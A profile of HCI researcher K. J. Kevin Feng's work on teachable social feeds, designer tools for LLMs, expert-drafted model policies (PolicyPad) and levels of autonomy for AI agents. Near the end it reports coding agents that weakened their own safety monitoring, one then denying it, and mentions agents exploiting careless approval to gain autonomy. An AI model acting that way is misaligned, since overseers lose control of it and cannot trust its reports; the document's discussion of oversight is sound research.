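# K. J. Kevin Feng: career and research on AI agents and AI policy

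## Education, doctoral work and early design research

K. J. Kevin Feng is a researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computer systems. He works at the University of Washington in Seattle, and most of his research asks how people who do not build AI systems can still shape what those systems do. Since late 2024 he has also asked how much an AI agent should do without its user. (An AI agent is software built on one or more AI models that takes actions in an environment, such as browsing the web or editing files.)

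Feng's motive predates his work on AI agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University that has published two of his essays, described it in an early biography page titled *Kevin Feng*. The Institute wrote that people with a stake in powerful technologies are losing agency to them because they cannot see how the technologies work, and that Feng wants to help them regain it. In different papers, these people have been social media users, product designers, legal experts and scientists.

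### Education and posts

Feng earned a B.S.E. in computer science from Princeton University in 2021, with a minor in visual arts. He also worked on tools to make large-scale research on web advertising more accessible at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He then began a doctorate in the University of Washington's Department of Human Centered Design and Engineering (HCDE). His funding includes a 2022 Herbold Fellowship in data science and computation and a 2023 grant from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which led to his research with domain experts on rules for language models. A later biography from the Knight First Amendment Institute also lists internships and part-time research posts at Microsoft Research and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

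Two University of Washington professors, Amy X. Zhang and David W. McDonald, co-authored much of Feng's doctoral work. Zhang is an associate professor in the Allen School of Computer Science and Engineering and heads the Social Futures Lab, which Feng lists in his online profile. McDonald is a professor in HCDE. Neither Knight biography mentions a formal adviser. In Feng's entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp (*K. J. Kevin Feng*), which runs to July 2025, every paper from 2023 onwards with Feng as first author has Zhang, McDonald or both as co-authors.

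Feng was still a doctoral student in spring 2026, according to the Allen School's (2026) report on that year's CHI, the largest HCI conference. Cocoa, a system for sharing work between researchers and AI agents, won a Best Paper Award there. The report is the latest dated statement of his role. His department has since included his papers in a running list of work by its faculty, doctoral students and research scientists, with entries on 17 April, 22 May and 2 July 2026 (HCDE, 2026).

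His first publications, from 2022, cover varied topics. He led a study of how American university students dealt with misinformation in private WhatsApp chats during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a small project on the shapes of word clouds. He was also second author on a paper closer to his later work, about what explanation people want when a recommendation system does *not* show them something.

### Feeds that users can teach

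In *Teachable Agents for End-User Empowerment in Personalized Feed Curation*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2023) examined the recommendation systems that sort social media feeds. A handful of companies decide how these feeds work for millions of people, which the three researchers call curatorial centralization. They argue that even when people see different posts, the same method selects them, and users did not choose that method. They cite a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* investigation of TikTok, in which more than 100 bot accounts, each with its own interests, were soon shown narrow niches of content based on a single measure, watch time.

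Users lose agency under this arrangement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang use a definition from a review of three decades of HCI research, in which agency means having choices that fit one's preferences and values, being able to pursue them, and keeping a sense of control. By this definition, openness alone does not give users agency. Twitter released the code of its main recommendation algorithm in March 2023, but reading it would not have let a user change the feed.

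People try to teach the algorithms anyway. Earlier researchers had found TikTok users rewatching videos they had understood the first time, and Twitter users misspelling words to hide posts from the algorithm. These users were not very confident that their tactics worked, and Facebook users felt that theirs were manipulative. Feng and his co-authors wanted to make this teaching open and honest. They based their approach on interactive machine teaching, in which a person with no training in machine learning picks some examples, shows the model what matters in each, and corrects its mistakes on new cases.

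Before designing anything, they needed to know what users would want to teach. Between January and April 2023, they asked 24 people, six each on Instagram, Mastodon, TikTok and Twitter, for screenshots of the first ten posts in their home feeds. Each participant arranged the ten posts in their preferred order on a shared online whiteboard, then wrote at least one "signal" for every post. A signal pairs a feature, which is an objective part of the post such as its author, with a characteristic, which is the participant's reason for caring about that feature, such as knowing the author in person. Participants could also attach an action, for example a notification whenever that author posts.

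Most participants cared more about who wrote a post than anything else about it, but their feeds did not reflect this. Four of the six Instagram users found nothing from close friends or acquaintances in their first ten posts, and one was somewhat dismayed to notice this only during the session. Participants had also made poor use of their existing controls. Several had built lists of accounts on Twitter or Mastodon but abandoned them because they took too much work to set up and maintain. Some relied on muting instead, including one who had muted about two-thirds of the accounts they followed on Instagram.

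Many participants wanted more control over their feeds, but many also thought, contrary to the essay's premise, that more control could spoil the experience. This was particularly true of those who opened TikTok to be entertained and were happy to let the algorithm choose. Feng, McDonald and Zhang concluded that a teachable feed should be a mode that people can enter and leave as they like. So the right amount of user involvement depends on what the user is doing at the time. Feng returned to this idea at much greater length in a 2025 essay on levels of autonomy for AI agents.

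The designs they proposed let users teach the system with little effort. When a user likes or dismisses a post, the screen shows its author, text, images, hashtags and topic separately, and the user taps the part that prompted the reaction. Saved posts go into collections, which also serve as teaching examples, and the user can switch off any collection that should not influence the feed. Each collection ends with a few suggested posts. If these don't fit the collection, the user knows that the system has not learned what belongs there. The main feed would end after a fixed number of posts, with a box at the bottom where the user could describe preferences in plain words. A large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and answers requests in ordinary language, would turn those words into settings.

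These designs had not been tested with users. The 24 participants sorted screenshots, and the three researchers acknowledge that the designs' practical value depends on testing. Their commercial argument is weaker. They suggest that a company could earn as much from fewer, better-targeted adverts if users taught the feed their interests, and most complaints about adverts in the study did concern irrelevance. But a company that earns more the longer people scroll has an obvious reason to avoid a feed that ends, and Feng and his co-authors concede that using taught preferences to target adverts without consent could itself invade privacy. Mastodon seems a more plausible place to start, because its code is open and its servers belong to many different people.

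Feng, Koo and colleagues developed the idea into a full CHI 2024 paper, *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences*. *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* (2025), by other researchers, lists it among the personalised approaches that give tools to end users.

### Designers and language models

Over the same months, Feng was also studying user experience (UX) designers, who have far more say over products than social media users do, but not much more say over the AI inside them. UX designers work out how a product should behave to meet its users' needs. They do much of this through UX prototyping, where they make quick, rough versions of a product to test with people and revise before building it. AI makes this harder because a designer can sketch a screen in minutes but has no easy way to sketch how a model will respond to a stranger's question.

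Feng published several papers on UX practitioners in 2023, including one on how they communicate AI as a design material and another, with McDonald, on an interactive approach to machine learning that would help them design for it. The paper with McDonald found that designers who used a visual tool to train a model themselves better understood how its properties related to their goals for the product.

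With LLMs, anyone who can write instructions in plain language can now alter how a model behaves. Feng, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) asked whether designers were doing so in *Canvil: Designerly Adaptation for LLM-Powered User Experiences*, which appeared at CHI 2025. Feng did the work while at Microsoft Research, and the co-authors included Q. Vera Liao and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft.

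The team began with half-hour interviews in June and July 2023 with 12 designers at a large international technology company who worked on products that used LLMs. Most had firm views on how the model should behave but no way to try them out. One wanted to see how AI-written summaries would read at 50, 100 and 150 characters, and had to ask engineers to run each version and send back the results. Another said such exchanges could take a couple of weeks. Some had tried public chatbots and developers' test pages, but found them too technical or too far removed from their design software.

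Feng and colleagues argue that designers need more than a friendlier place to write prompts, because they are making a product rather than a prompt. One interviewee, for example, wanted the model in an entertainment product to sound enthusiastic. Even if it did, people's enjoyment of the product would also depend on everything else on the screen, and only a study with users could show whether they enjoyed it. The team therefore proposed "designerly adaptation", in which designers translate their requirements into instructions for the model, see how it behaves inside the product, and then revise the instructions, the interface or the requirements.

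To study this in practice they built Canvil, a small add-on for the design program Figma. It appears on the design canvas as a card with a form of five fields:

- the model's role, character and tone
- the people who will use it
- the steps it should follow
- how it should respond to sensitive or off-topic requests
- examples of good inputs and outputs

Canvil assembles the answers into a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that applies to everything users type, and sends it to one of OpenAI's models. The designer can test the result in a box below the form. Canvil can also read text from a mock-up of the product and write the model's reply back into it, so that the designer sees the reply where a user would. Designers can quickly compare variations by copying a card and changing one field, and several people can edit the same card together. Canvil uses the name "creative randomness"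 for the setting that engineers call temperature, which had confused designers in the interviews.

Seventeen designers in six groups then used Canvil on a design task. They alternated between revising the model's instructions and their interface designs, using each to inform the other, and they saw promise in sharing the work with colleagues, including non-designers. This is good evidence that designers can help adapt a model when they have a suitable tool, but not that the resulting products are better. Feng and colleagues treated Canvil as a technology probe, a working prototype meant to reveal how people work, so they did not compare it with another tool. All the interviews that shaped Canvil came from a single company.

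Canvil's form is also a short, private version of the written rules for model behaviour that Feng later worked on with domain experts. He and his colleagues built PolicyPad, presented at CHI 2026, so that a group could draft such rules and test them at the same time.

### The 2025 governance workshop

On 10 April 2025 Feng joined a Knight Institute panel on the democratic and economic impacts of AI agents, with Peter Henderson of Princeton, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Daniel Susskind of King's College London. On 27 April he helped run the first workshop on sociotechnical AI governance at CHI, held in Yokohama and online. A sociotechnical approach considers a technology together with the people and institutions around it.

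*Sociotechnical AI Governance* (Feng, Pang et al., 2025) presents the case for the workshop in terms of challenges and opportunities for HCI. Microsoft listed nine organisers in its conference programme, with Feng first. According to the workshop's website, STAIG@CHI'25, they came from universities including Washington and Carnegie Mellon, as well as from Microsoft Research and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation. The day included poster sessions, a panel and a session for developing new ideas. Feng (2025) reported that the morning poster session was full. Roel Dobbe of TU Delft gave the keynote on whether interventions against algorithmic harm are as sociotechnical as the harm itself.

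## Writing rules for language models with domain experts

An LLM policy is a written set of rules and guidelines for how a language model should behave. The term does not refer to legislation. A developer can train a model to follow the policy, or put the text in the model's system prompt, as Canvil does with a designer's answers.

OpenAI calls its policy the Model Spec and first published it in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes a small set of hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from a larger set of defaults, which they can. For example, a hard rule forbids helping a user make a bomb. The policy against abuse is only a default, so the model will usually roast a user who asks it to. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. In the current version, from January 2026, Anthropic mostly explains why it wants its model, Claude, to act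 in certain ways. Claude uses the text to produce some of its own training data.

Developers write most of these rules themselves. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) considered this dangerous in mental health and law, because rules drafted without practitioners can overlook serious safety problems, and the model may then fail users in a crisis. They also observed that developers often hire outside experts to test models before release, but had documented little similar work on the rules. More such work has since been documented. More than 170 clinicians helped improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and the company updated the Model Spec as part of the same effort. OpenAI also previewed its rules for users under 18 with the American Psychological Association.

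### Starting from cases

The 2023 OpenAI grant paid for Feng's first project in this area, which collected examples instead of rules. Feng's team was one of ten that OpenAI chose from nearly 1,000 applicants.

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the common problem that people can accept principles such as "be helpful" and "be harmless" and still disagree about what they require. Common-law courts deal with this partly through precedent. The paper proposes a similar collection of cases for AI, each pairing a question someone might ask with a judgement about which kinds of reply are acceptable. A model could then draw on similar cases when answering a new question.

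They tried this with legal advice. They gathered 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum, and in August 2023 discussed them with 20 legal experts in six online workshops. The experts considered five types of reply, ranging from a content warning to a specific answer that cites laws, and explained which facts would change their choice. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data. The experts wanted to know where the game operated, whether children played it and whether advertisers collected data too. GPT-4 then rewrote the question to vary one such fact at a time. In one version the advertisers collected nothing, in another they kept what they collected, and in a third they shared it with the company.

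Members of the public would then rate each type of reply for appropriateness and harm. This stage was still a design, and the team had not decided how many ratings would be enough. They also did not test whether a model with access to the cases gives better answers. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo writes that the main benefit of the approach is that it aligns models through detailed examples, which could in theory guide them more specifically. Caputo also notes that people may agree about particular cases even when they would find it hard to agree on a broader principle. Caputo has since begun working with the team.

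### The OpenAI workshops

From January to April 2024, Feng's team watched experts write rules for how OpenAI's models should respond to questions about mental health. OpenAI held 19 online workshops over 15 weeks with nine clinical mental health experts, all in the United States. Feng's team and other outside researchers helped run them. The experts sorted sample user messages into categories, then drafted, merged and voted on rules in a shared spreadsheet.

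The experts' biggest difficulty was that they never saw their rules in action. In one workshop, they wrote a rule against the model minimising a user's feelings. One expert explained that this can sometimes help when a clinician does it, but that a model would have difficulty identifying when. The experts had no model that followed the rule, so they could not find out whether it worked or had side effects. They were free to experiment with public chatbots during the workshops, but Feng and colleagues did not see anyone do so.

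The experts also spent a lot of time on wording, which the facilitators thought an LLM could tidy up later. Discussion improved when the experts had sample conversations to look at. After reading a message about "dark thoughts", one expert wanted the model to ask how serious the thoughts were and how long they had lasted. Another suggested a safety rating from zero to ten, and a third wanted the model to ask what therapy the user could afford. The experts enjoyed working together in real time and settled many disagreements quickly.

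That last finding deserves some caution, because OpenAI and its data partners recruited and paid the experts, who gave their opinions in a group interview at the final workshop, though Feng's team analysed the data and published separately from the company. The finding that the experts lacked a test model is more reliable, since it depends on what tools they had and not on how they felt about the sessions.

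In *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (2024), Feng, Cheong and colleagues turned the four observations into principles for a new practice called LLM policy prototyping. The paper doesn't name OpenAI or the field of expertise. A small group drafts an LLM policy, tests its effect on the model as they write, and revises it immediately. The idea comes from UX prototyping. It suits language models better than governments because a new system prompt changes a model's next reply, while a public policy can take years to show its effects.

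They contrasted this with Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which Anthropic asked a representative sample of Americans to propose and vote on principles, then trained a model on the results. Participants could not try out a model that followed their principles while they were writing them, so they had no chance to fix any that did not work as intended.

### How PolicyPad works

PolicyPad is software for running such a session. The experts from the OpenAI workshops commented on three successive prototypes. A group works in a shared document similar to Google Docs. The facilitator supplies general objectives, a few scenarios (sample conversations between a user and a chatbot) and a short list of heuristics (standards the policy itself should meet). UX designers check a screen against a similar list in a method called heuristic evaluation.

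One starting heuristic was that the policy should draw on real professional practice. This led one of the mental health groups to discuss motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which a therapist helps clients find their own reasons for change. The group turned parts of it into a rule that the model should, among other things, repeat or paraphrase what the user has said.

Once a group has drafted a rule, each member can test it privately in a sidebar. The sidebar contains the scenarios and a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with the current policy in its system prompt. Feng and colleagues chose this model because it was capable but had no detailed policy trained into it beyond basic guardrails. A member can ask for a new reply to the last message, or continue the conversation to see how the model responds to something harder. Anyone who wants to discuss a change before it affects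 the model can write it in a "drafting block", which the model ignores.

When a reply looks wrong, a member can put the whole conversation on everyone's screen, and the group can rewrite the reply together. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, compares the new reply with the policy and suggests a rule that would steer the model towards that reply. Saving the policy generates new replies for every scenario and triggers an automatic check against the heuristics. The group can overrule this check.

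The mental health group soon made an exception to its rule by listing situations in which a therapist may have to break confidentiality, including suicidal thoughts and an immediate risk of harm, and telling the model to avoid motivational interviewing in them. Another group wanted the model to give crisis hotlines in such cases with very little surrounding text. The mental health group also realised that the facilitator did not understand some of its terms, so it added heuristics that called for definitions and examples.

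Feng and colleagues attribute this revision to the experts' discussion of their own practice and do not mention a bad reply from the model prompting it. Other edits began with the model's behaviour. For example, one legal expert noticed the model judging whether a risk was worth taking, which seemed to overstep its role. PolicyPad therefore seems to help in two fairly separate ways, by giving experts a model to test and something useful to discuss.

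### Testing PolicyPad with 22 experts

Feng and colleagues evaluated PolicyPad with eight groups, with a total of 10 experts in mental health and 12 in law. Five of the mental health experts had also taken part in the OpenAI workshops. Each group spent 25 minutes drafting one set of rules in PolicyPad and 25 minutes drafting another in a simpler baseline system. One set covered the model's tone and the other its guardrails, and the researchers varied the order and which system each group used for which set. The baseline had the same shared editor and model in a sidebar, but no built-in scenarios or heuristics. Participants could ask for a separate document containing the opening messages of the scenarios.

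The researchers then looked for rules that added something to existing policies. They compared each rule with the April 2025 Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and a set of principles from earlier workshops with legal experts. GPT-4.1 first screened the rules using three prompts that defined novelty differently, and only rules that passed all three were kept. Two members of the research team then judged the remaining rules separately. Their initial agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 (zero is chance-level agreement and one is perfect agreement). They discussed their differences and counted the two rules they still could not agree on as not novel.

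| | PolicyPad | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Novel rules | 40 | 10 |
| Share of all rules written | 51.9% | 18.2% |

Many of the novel rules concerned when the model should send a user to a human professional. One legal group wanted it to answer questions about what a person *can* do, but refer them to a lawyer for questions about what they *should* do. Other rules set out procedures, such as telling users early that the conversation is not confidential. Several groups wanted the model to ask for essential facts before helping. A legal answer can be useless without the user's jurisdiction, and one mental health group wanted the model to find out how long a problem had lasted and what the person had already tried.

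The difference in novelty is large, but its cause is unclear because PolicyPad gave groups several features at once, including a heuristic that explicitly called for professional knowledge. PolicyPad also used o4-mini to suggest rules, and the experts accepted every suggestion, so some of the novelty may have come from the model.

The published texts used for comparison have also changed, so some of the 40 rules might not count as novel today. Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles in January 2026, and OpenAI has since added material on delusions, mania and indirect signs of suicide risk to the Model Spec. Other rules may never have been new to the developers, because OpenAI says the Model Spec leaves out many internal policy distinctions, and the company has separate, detailed guides to how its models should handle sensitive conversations.

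Experts also rated policies that another group in their field had written. They gave policies from both systems 4 out of 5 for covering important considerations and for how much they agreed with them, with no significant difference on either question. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the systems differed mainly in novelty. That seems right, but a novel policy isn't necessarily a good one, and the study offers no evidence that PolicyPad produces better policies or that users would be safer under them.

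It is also unclear how well the rules would work if a model were trained on them. Llama had the policy in its instructions, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on their policies. OpenAI acknowledges that a trained model can learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Feng and colleagues reply that they meant the policies as rough drafts. They would hold these sessions after a model's basic safety training but before a developer commits to more expensive training on the policy, and they leave turning a draft into a finished policy to later research. This is a fair answer for a prototype, but they have not yet done the most important test, which is to train a model on the rules.

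The experts did not always agree. Mental health experts argued over whether a model should ever act like a therapist, perhaps as a stopgap while someone waits for care. Legal experts were split on whether it should recommend actions. Those in an earlier study that Feng co-wrote had unanimously said it should not, so a different panel can evidently produce different rules. Feng and colleagues suggest further sessions with scenarios chosen to probe each dispute. They also noticed that participants rarely challenged others in their group, possibly out of politeness, so some disagreements may have gone unspoken.

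### Where the public comes in

Even experts who agree with one another do not represent the public, and nearly all of these experts worked in the United States. Feng and colleagues argued in 2024 that the relevant expert could be anyone with deep experience of a subject, such as a teacher adapting a model for a local school. The PolicyPad team went further and proposed many parallel sessions, modeled on citizens' assemblies, whose results would feed into regional or national ones, but they have not tried this.

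Two papers that Feng co-wrote but did not lead approach the problem more directly. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) propose that the public decide what a model should achieve and that experts write the rules most likely to achieve it. They argue that when people are asked to judge a rule, their answers mix what they want to happen with what they predict the rule will do. Two people may both want a chatbot to keep a suicidal user alive, yet disagree about a rule because one of them is wrong about its effects.

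The team tested this on three kinds of mental health query. About 300 Americans suggested outcomes and values, which GPT-4 condensed into objectives and seven mental health experts refined. Another group of about 300 then voted. Support for the final sets of objectives ranged from 96% to 98%, and was at least 92% in every demographic group the team examined. Support was 76% in an earlier process that asked the public about a policy itself.

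The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of query, and GPT-4o graded replies against them. The overall score is a weighted average:

score = Σ(aᵣ × wᵣ) ÷ Σwᵣ

Here aᵣ runs from −1, when a reply breaks rule *r*, to 1, when the reply follows it. The weight wᵣ reflects how much the experts expected the rule to help with the objectives. It is the share of experts who thought the rule would help an objective minus the share who thought it would hurt, averaged across the objectives. On 65 test replies, the scores correlated strongly with experts' judgements of whether a reply served the objectives (r = 0.841).

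The near-unanimous public support is less impressive than it looks. Hardly anyone would oppose an objective such as helping a user avoid impulsive actions, and the harder choices come when two good objectives conflict. Konya and colleagues say that objectives are easier to agree on than policies. Their participants were also unusually keen on AI. 19% were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52% in a national survey.

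One of their smaller results is relevant to PolicyPad. Experts' personal support for a rule had a weak negative correlation (−0.17 on average) with how useful the rule proved in scoring replies. Their ratings of a rule's importance, given after they had considered its effect on each objective, correlated somewhat better with usefulness, at 0.29. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to rely heavily on PolicyPad's agreement ratings, and to ask experts what a rule will do before asking whether they like it.

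Neither method obliges a developer to use the results. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, a position paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, set out six "Democracy Levels" for how much power a company or government has handed over:

- **L0:** it decides alone.
- **L1:** a democratic process informs its decision.
- **L2:** the process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under criteria set in advance.
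- **L3:** the decision is binding.
- **L4:** binding processes start automatically under agreed conditions.
- **L5:** the democratic system also controls when and how such processes take place.

They place Collective Constitutional AI at L1 because Anthropic could still decide what to do with the public's principles. OpenAI's workshops with nine clinicians would not reach even L1, since the experts did not represent the people the rules would affect. Expertise still matters in the framework, which assesses separately whether participants are well informed and whether they are representative. Sessions like those in PolicyPad could provide expert knowledge to a public body that made the final decision.

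Ovadya and colleagues agree that regulation is crucial, but respond to the objection that governments should make these rules by arguing that companies can act faster, know more about their systems and operate across borders. They also think that sharing power could harm a company less than losing public trust or being forced to break up. That may be true, but their examples show how little power companies have given to representative groups of the public. Meta's public forums on AI are at L1. Its Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public, and the board's advice on broader policy is not binding.

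## Five levels of autonomy for AI agents

A user can ignore a bad answer from a chatbot, but an AI agent may send an email or pay a bill before the user notices a mistake. To shape what an agent does, people therefore need a say while it is working, as well as in the rules it starts with. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) considered how much of a say developers should give people. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay as part of a project on AI and democratic freedoms.

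"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" mainly argues that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can keep an agent's capabilities and environment the same and still choose how much it does without its user, so even a very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action. A much weaker agent can work alone if its task is simple and narrow. Most benchmarks measure whether an agent can finish a task alone, which encourages people to assume that agents simply become more autonomous as they become more capable.

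### Autonomy and agency

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, two terms that many researchers use interchangeably. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the tools an agent has. An intention here is whatever prompts an action, so an AI system does not need a mind to have one. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement.

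For example, an agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background of an application and works through thousands of sums unsupervised. An agent that has many tools but regularly stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Developers and regulators can therefore limit an agent by taking away tools or by making it involve its user more.

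Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so the user need not be a person. A chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent is that agent's user, even if the agent asks the chatbot to clarify something.

### One request at five levels

Each level takes its name from the user's role. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five with the same agent, which can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate programs on the user's computer. In every example, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

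| Level | User's role | Who plans | When the agent asks | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | User | Before any action of its own | The whole workflow |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both | Often | Can edit the plan and the agent's work, or take over |
| L3 | Consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | When it needs preferences, expertise or direction | Can pause the agent and request changes |
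| L4 | Approver | Agent | When it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Can approve or reject, and choose in advance what needs approval |
| L5 | Observer | Agent | Never | Can read activity logs and switch the agent off |

At L1, the user decides to read some reports before looking for data. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises a report at the click of a button, and later offers to complete lines of code. Feng and colleagues think this level suits expert work where mistakes have serious consequences and someone must be accountable. It also suits people trying to learn a skill.

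At L2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, assigning the reading to the agent and keeping the hypotheses and data analysis for themselves. The two then work in parallel. When the agent reaches an article behind a paywall, it notifies the user, who tells it to skip the article. If the agent starts making up references, the user can take over. Feng's earlier system, Cocoa, divides work in a similar way. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, at L2.

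An L3 agent does most of the work, and the user may have no way to edit its output directly. A user who wants to review the research questions before any data analysis has to tell the agent, which then rewrites the plan. The agent also asks which areas of the literature to explore and whether its sources look reliable. It has to ask at the right times and about things this user can help with, so the two may need a training period.

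At L4, the user can see the plan, but the agent does not ask for comments on it. The agent chooses its own datasets and interrupts the user only when it needs something like a password. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm, whereas an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. L4 saves the user effort on tasks with many low-stakes decisions, but users may stop paying attention and approve everything. Feng and colleagues worry that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit this to gain more autonomy.

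The L5 agent works around every obstacle and delivers a finished report with its own data analysis and charts. Feng and colleagues suggest that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors can build up with nobody to correct them. They think such an agent could be justified when it works in a closed environment where it cannot affect the outside world, or when the material is so complex that a user would introduce more errors than they fixed.

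### Autonomy certificates

To make these choices visible to others, Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The issuer would be a third party, which could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the AI evaluator METR, or a company.

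The developer would give the certifying body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. Feng and colleagues borrow the idea from safety cases, in which a developer argues that a system is safe in a given setting. The certifying body would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the developer would receive a certificate that other developers and agents could read. Otherwise, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case.

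A change to the agent or its environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, giving the agent a tool that edits databases creates new situations in which it should perhaps ask for approval. The developer would then have to apply again, although the certifying body could review minor updates more quickly.

Certificates could help developers combine agents made by different companies. Agents in an all-L1 system would all wait for instructions, while agents in an all-L5 system might communicate so little that the system would be hard to steer or debug. Certificates could also improve companies' safety frameworks, some of which treat an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one click of approval to earn the same money is about as risky. This is a good point, but it also shows that a certificate might be a poor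 measure of risk, since the two agents would have different levels and almost the same risk.

### Measuring autonomy

A certifying body would need a way to test an agent's level. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts a set of tasks with a user on standby. The user, who can be a person or another AI agent, gives no help in the first round. If the agent misses the pass mark, the user offers the kind of help typical of L4, then L3, and so on until the agent passes. The user's records of this help determine the level.

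In an invented example, the pass mark is 80%, and an agent scores 50% with no help, 65% when the user approves or rejects its actions, and 82% when it can also consult the user about what to do. It would be an L3 agent. To save money, testers could start at the level they expect and move up or down.

However, this evaluation measures how much help the agent needs, which depends heavily on its capability. If the developer only replaced the model with a better one and the agent could then score 85% alone, the evaluation would move it from L3 to L5, even though it would still be designed to consult its user. The pass mark also affects the level, because at 60% the original agent would have been L4. A weak agent with no way to ask for help is L5 by design, but it might fail every round.

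Feng and colleagues seem to confuse the involvement an agent requests with the involvement it needs. They write that an evaluation should measure how much it requests, but their procedure finds the minimum it needs. An agent may request much more help than it needs because its developer wants the user to stay involved, a possibility the essay defends. Assisted evaluation could still help a developer decide which level would give acceptable results. To check a certificate, though, testers would also need to give the agent tasks it could finish alone and see whether it still stopped to ask.

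Researchers can also assess an agent's autonomy by reading its code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) did this for ten applications built on AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. AutoGen has a setting that determines whether an agent always waits for human input, asks only about when to stop, or never asks. Three researchers rated this and four other features of each application: the actions its agents can take, the environment they work in, how they interact, and how easily someone can monitor them. Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, meaning their agents never consult the user.

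This comes closer to measuring autonomy as a design decision, without running a potentially harmful agent. The raters agreed fairly well overall (Fleiss' kappa of 0.64) but poorly on what actions the agents could take (0.30). Two of the five features, actions and environment, have more to do with what Feng and colleagues call agency than with autonomy.

Feng and colleagues object that code does not show how agents and users interact. Cihon and colleagues largely concede this. They ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every click, and answer that it may depend on which actions need approval. The two methods would probably work better together, since code inspection can show what the developer intended and sessions with users can show what happens in use.

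### The dispute over fully autonomous agents

Some researchers think developers should not build the most autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed research, product marketing and industry surveys, and sorted the benefits and risks of agents under 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy. They concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control, and found no clear benefit from full autonomy. They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

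However, their fully autonomous agent differs from an L5 agent. They rank agents by how much of a program the AI model controls, and their highest level is a system that can write and run its own code beyond preset limits. The agent in Feng's example can run code at every level, so even its L2 version might count as fully autonomous if nothing restricted that code. The unsupervised calculator agent would not, although it has high autonomy in Feng's sense.

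Mitchell and colleagues' strongest argument is about security. When developers control all the code available to an agent, they can, for example, stop it from communicating with outsiders. But an agent that writes new code could cause a breach they did not foresee. This is a good reason to restrict what such agents can access and not rely on an approval button alone. The review gives weaker support for a ban, because it lists plausible harms without measuring them, and the fact that risk rises with each level of autonomy does not by itself show where to stop.

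In practice the two groups want similar things. Mitchell and colleagues also call for clear levels of autonomy and reliable ways for people to override agents, and Feng and colleagues keep an off-switch even at L5. They differ mainly over whether an agent should ever work without the user's involvement, either because its environment is closed or because people would only make the results worse.

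Both groups also rely on agents staying within the limits developers set. In October 2026, OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring, one of which then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI did not connect these cases to autonomy levels, but they suggest that an agent could also misread an instruction to ask for approval, so a certificate should not depend on instructions alone. A block in the surrounding software should be more reliable, provided the agent cannot change that software.

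### Later criticism

Approval can also fail because of the person giving it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), two of whom had earlier opposed fully autonomous agents, criticise Feng's essay and several other accounts of the user's changing role for overlooking how mentally demanding each role is (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). An approver has to judge every decision as an expert would, keep track of a long plan and anticipate what could go wrong, often while doing their own work. After many requests, people stop reading what they approve. They may also lose the skills they need to notice a mistake, because the agent now does the work that kept those skills fresh.

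The criticism is partly unfair, since Feng and colleagues list careless approval among the open problems at L4. But their levels describe what an agent requires of its user, not how well the user does it. If someone approves everything without reading it, an L4 agent is not much different from an L5 agent. Certifying bodies could address this by testing users along with agents. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether users catch them, and asking users to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.

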